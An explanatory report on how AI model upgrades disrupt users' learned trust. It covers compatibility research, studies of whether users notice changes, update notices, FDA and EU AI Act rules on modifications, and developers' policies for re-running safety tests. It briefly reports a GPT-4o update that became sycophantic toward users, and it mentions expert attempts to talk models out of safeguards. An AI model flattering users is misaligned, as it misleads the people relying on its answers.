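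After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, Marvin now made mistakes on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. For another group, it began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. The first group did better than players who kept the old Marvin. The second group did worse than those players, even though its Marvin had also become more accurate, and the group's results stabilised only once it had learned the new pattern of errors.

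Some arithmetic with the same payments shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a player knows the old errors perfectly, accepts the other 80 labels in every 100 and computes the rest:

| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, all 15 errors on trusted objects | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

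With no new errors, earnings rise by 20 cents to $3.40 once the player discovers the five extra objects that Marvin now gets right. But each wrong label the player trusts costs 20 cents, because the player loses the usual 4 cents and pays the 16-cent penalty. One unexpected error per 100 objects therefore cancels the gain from a 5-point rise in accuracy. If the penalty were only 4 cents, two or three such errors would cancel it.

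The game exaggerates the problem in one way. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not spot a wrong label by looking at the object, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. On the other hand, players saw the result of every decision immediately, which few users of real systems do.

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how well an upgrade preserves what users have learned. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It equals 1 minus the negative flip rate, if that rate is calculated as a share of the old version's correct answers. In the 1,000-case example, the score is between 91% and 98%. By Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new version gets every case wrong that the old version got right, although they write that it is 0 if all the new version's errors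 are new.

Backward Compatibility ML, an open-source library that builds on this work, also measures the share of the new version's errors that the old version made too. In the 1,000-case example, this share is between 0% and 75%. At 75%, a user who had learned to check every case the old version got wrong would already be checking three-quarters of the new version's errors. The errors that harm a given user are the new ones in cases that user no longer checks.

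Ordinary retraining does little to preserve the correct answers that users rely on. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The AUC rose every time, but the compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, were only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths. If the old version of that model was right in more than 62.5% of cases, the new one was less accurate overall, so the upgrade may have improved the ranking of patients by risk while making the yes/no predictions worse.

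Penalizing new errors during training raises the compatibility score, and in these tests the first improvements reduced accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one test, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gain ranged from 4% for some users to 60% for another. The "users" were groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the test does not show how real people would respond.

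### Do users notice an upgrade?

Later studies of reliance after an upgrade used different tasks, so they extend the Marvin result without replicating it. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, a face recognition model from either 2017 or 2021 suggested possible matches. Participants did not know which model they were using, and after each round they judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

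People correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, 57% said so, and when it had not, 62% still said it had. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but these figures suggest that people tended to answer "different" either way.

The two models differed greatly. The old one returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. Participants rated the new model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they did respond to its quality. The portrait usually changed from round to round, which made it hard to tell whether better results came from a new model or an easier face.

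Mohanty and colleagues describe the benefit to users as minimal. People found 63% of the correct matches shown on screen when using the new model and 56% when using the old one, and their false positives did not change significantly. But these percentages leave out correct matches that the model never showed. The old model retrieved 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. If these rates can be multiplied, people using the new model would find about 48% of all correct matches, up from about 30%, so the upgrade may have helped a good deal without anyone recognising it.

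Users did notice the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, because the flattery was visible in single answers, unlike a small lean in yes/no answers.

### What should a notice say?

The simplest notice tells users that the version has changed. This helps anyone who keeps a record of the system's performance, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. In the portrait study, people who believed that the model had changed scrolled through two more results on average and otherwise behaved much as before. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo identification website for two weeks. These users knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but the researchers did not tell them how the models differed.

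The ten users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also developed conflicting theories. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another user trusted the old one to take in a wider range of features. One user found the old model slower, although both took the same time. With so few people, the proportions mean little, but the conflicting theories show how users come up with their own explanations when a notice gives no details.

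There is better evidence for showing users where the versions differ. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people, who trained a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers replaced the agent with the ready-made version that best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board where they had just made corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

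When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of those who saw the largest difference chose correctly, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the familiar board. All of them had heard beforehand that updates can do harm, so a general warning was not enough. The familiar board was also sometimes misleading. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, but only 65% improved it across all 18 test boards.

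People in both groups rated the explanations about equally (4.98 and 4.90), so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a notice works. The group that received updates automatically got only a text notice and ended with the worst agents. This doesn't prove that such notices fail, because that group could not reject an update.

Solomon and colleagues compared scores to find the most revealing board, so they needed to know which version did better. A hospital can make the same comparison using archived cases with known outcomes. It should show doctors both the errors the upgrade fixed and the ones it introduced, since a doctor who sees only new errors may start to overrule a better system.

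A good notice can also be short. In the 1,000-case example, it could list two changes: 19% of yes answers are now wrong, up from 17%, and 1.6% of no answers are wrong, down from 7.1%. A doctor who reads this knows to trust a no much more than before and a yes slightly less. If the new errors are concentrated in one group, the notice should name that group.

Even specific notices have limits. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers "update cards" that list changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. He notes that developers could not keep up with writing these cards if a system changed every other day, and that general figures may not help a doctor with an individual patient. In his example, two patients with the same symptoms receive different diagnoses, one before an update and one after it. Two such patients can also receive different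 diagnoses on the same day if their hospitals update their copies of the system separately.

Explaining such differences is harder than reporting them. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes a method that compares how much each version relies on each input. It could show, for instance, that a new version gives more weight to age, but someone would still have to judge whether it should. Hatherley also warns that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model's reasoning and can make people overconfident.

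#### Relearning from experience

Players in the Marvin game recovered because they saw the result of every decision. In practice, recovery takes longer. If the new version is wrong about one in five elderly patients, a doctor has to see 14 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error (0.8¹⁴ is about 4%). If it is wrong about one in 20, she has to see 59, which takes about 12 weeks at five such patients a week. She also has to wait until the outcomes are known, and one error is hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

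Users may also generalise too far from one failure. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data on how people revise their expectations of AI, notes that a single failure can make users more sceptical in later tasks, even quite different ones. None of the studies described here compared a plain notice, a list of changed cases and a period of practice in the same experiment. Users could practise on archived cases where the versions disagree and see the known outcome after each one. This would combine practice with showing users what changed, without the wait for new outcomes.

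### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

Official approval raises a similar question, because a regulator assesses one version of a system and the manufacturer may want to sell another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices agree with it in advance on a plan for future changes. Its current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA accepts a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

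Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. Its three parts are easiest to follow with an example, such as software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis:

1. **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software every year on X-rays from more makes of machine, for the same purpose and the same kinds of patients.
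2. **The protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each modification. It might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 40% on X-rays that nobody used for training.
3. **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

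Whether a plan can catch a new bias depends largely on the test in its protocol. At the old threshold, the new version of Lunit's software in the Vietnamese study would fail the test in this example, because its specificity was only 23.1%. It would pass at the higher threshold that restored the old sensitivity. If the protocol required only that the AUC not fall, it would pass at any threshold, because its AUC had risen slightly. A protocol therefore needs limits on each kind of error, for each group that matters, at the threshold clinics will use.

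A plan covers only modifications that it describes and that pass the protocol's tests. The plan in the example would not cover using the tuberculosis software to look for lung cancer as well. A change outside the plan doesn't always require a new application, though. The manufacturer must apply the ordinary rules, which for many devices depend on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

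The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding. A plan also governs only the manufacturer's own changes. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the scores can shift without any action by the manufacturer, and the hospital would have to check for that itself.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These are systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and systems that can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

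Under the Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

This resembles the American approach, but the provider often has more discretion. For many uses, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The definition also sets no numerical limit on how much accuracy may change. A recruitment system that became more accurate but began to reject qualified women more often might well no longer comply, but the provider would discover this only by comparing errors within groups.

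More detailed rules are on the way. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. The dates have also moved:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Classified by use, such as recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
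| Part of a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives both dates, and the law firm Arthur Cox says that the first was originally 2 August 2026.

That original date still matters for upgrades because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Slaughter and May says in *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* that the draft guidelines keep 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems classified by use. A system launched in 2027 would therefore not be exempt. An older system could lose its exemption through a major upgrade, which gives its provider a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

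A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy points out in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A hospital that retrained a supplier's software on its own patients' data might have to assess the software as if the hospital had built it.

### When do developers reuse old safety tests?

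Companies that build general-purpose models also have to decide when a new version needs fresh tests, for example of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of their safety policies have tied this decision to how much more capable the model has become. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

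In August 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Opus 4, so the policy did not require a new assessment. The company ran automated tests anyway. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was similar. It covered every new frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, but it covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

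This kind of rule makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that is barely more capable than its predecessor is unlikely to have gained a major new one. It is much less suited to finding a new bias. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update changed what the model tended to say, and a test for increased capability would not measure that change.

#### For and against reuse

The main argument for reusing old results is that full testing is slow and expensive. Mohanty and colleagues note that exhaustive tests become impractical once people use a model for purposes its developer never planned for. Delaying an update can also do harm, because users keep encountering the old version's errors. And some updates change little, such as the one from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash in the search-grading study.

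The argument against reusing trust and approval after an upgrade is that the size of a software change doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. One extra line in Claude Code's prompt and a GPT-4o update that OpenAI expected to be subtle both caused harm that tests before release had missed. These cases became known because something went wrong, so they show that small changes can matter but not how often they do.

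The evidence more strongly supports reusing an earlier evaluation when the developer has measured how much the outputs changed. If experts have already graded the old version's answers, they need to grade only the new answers that differ in substance. This reduces the grading by 97% when the versions differ on 3% of requests, but by only 60% when they differ on 40%.

This approach works for fixed sets of requests but not for tests in which experts improvise, such as a long attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards, because the conversation goes differently with each version. Those tests are often the most expensive to repeat, and their old results are the hardest to carry over.
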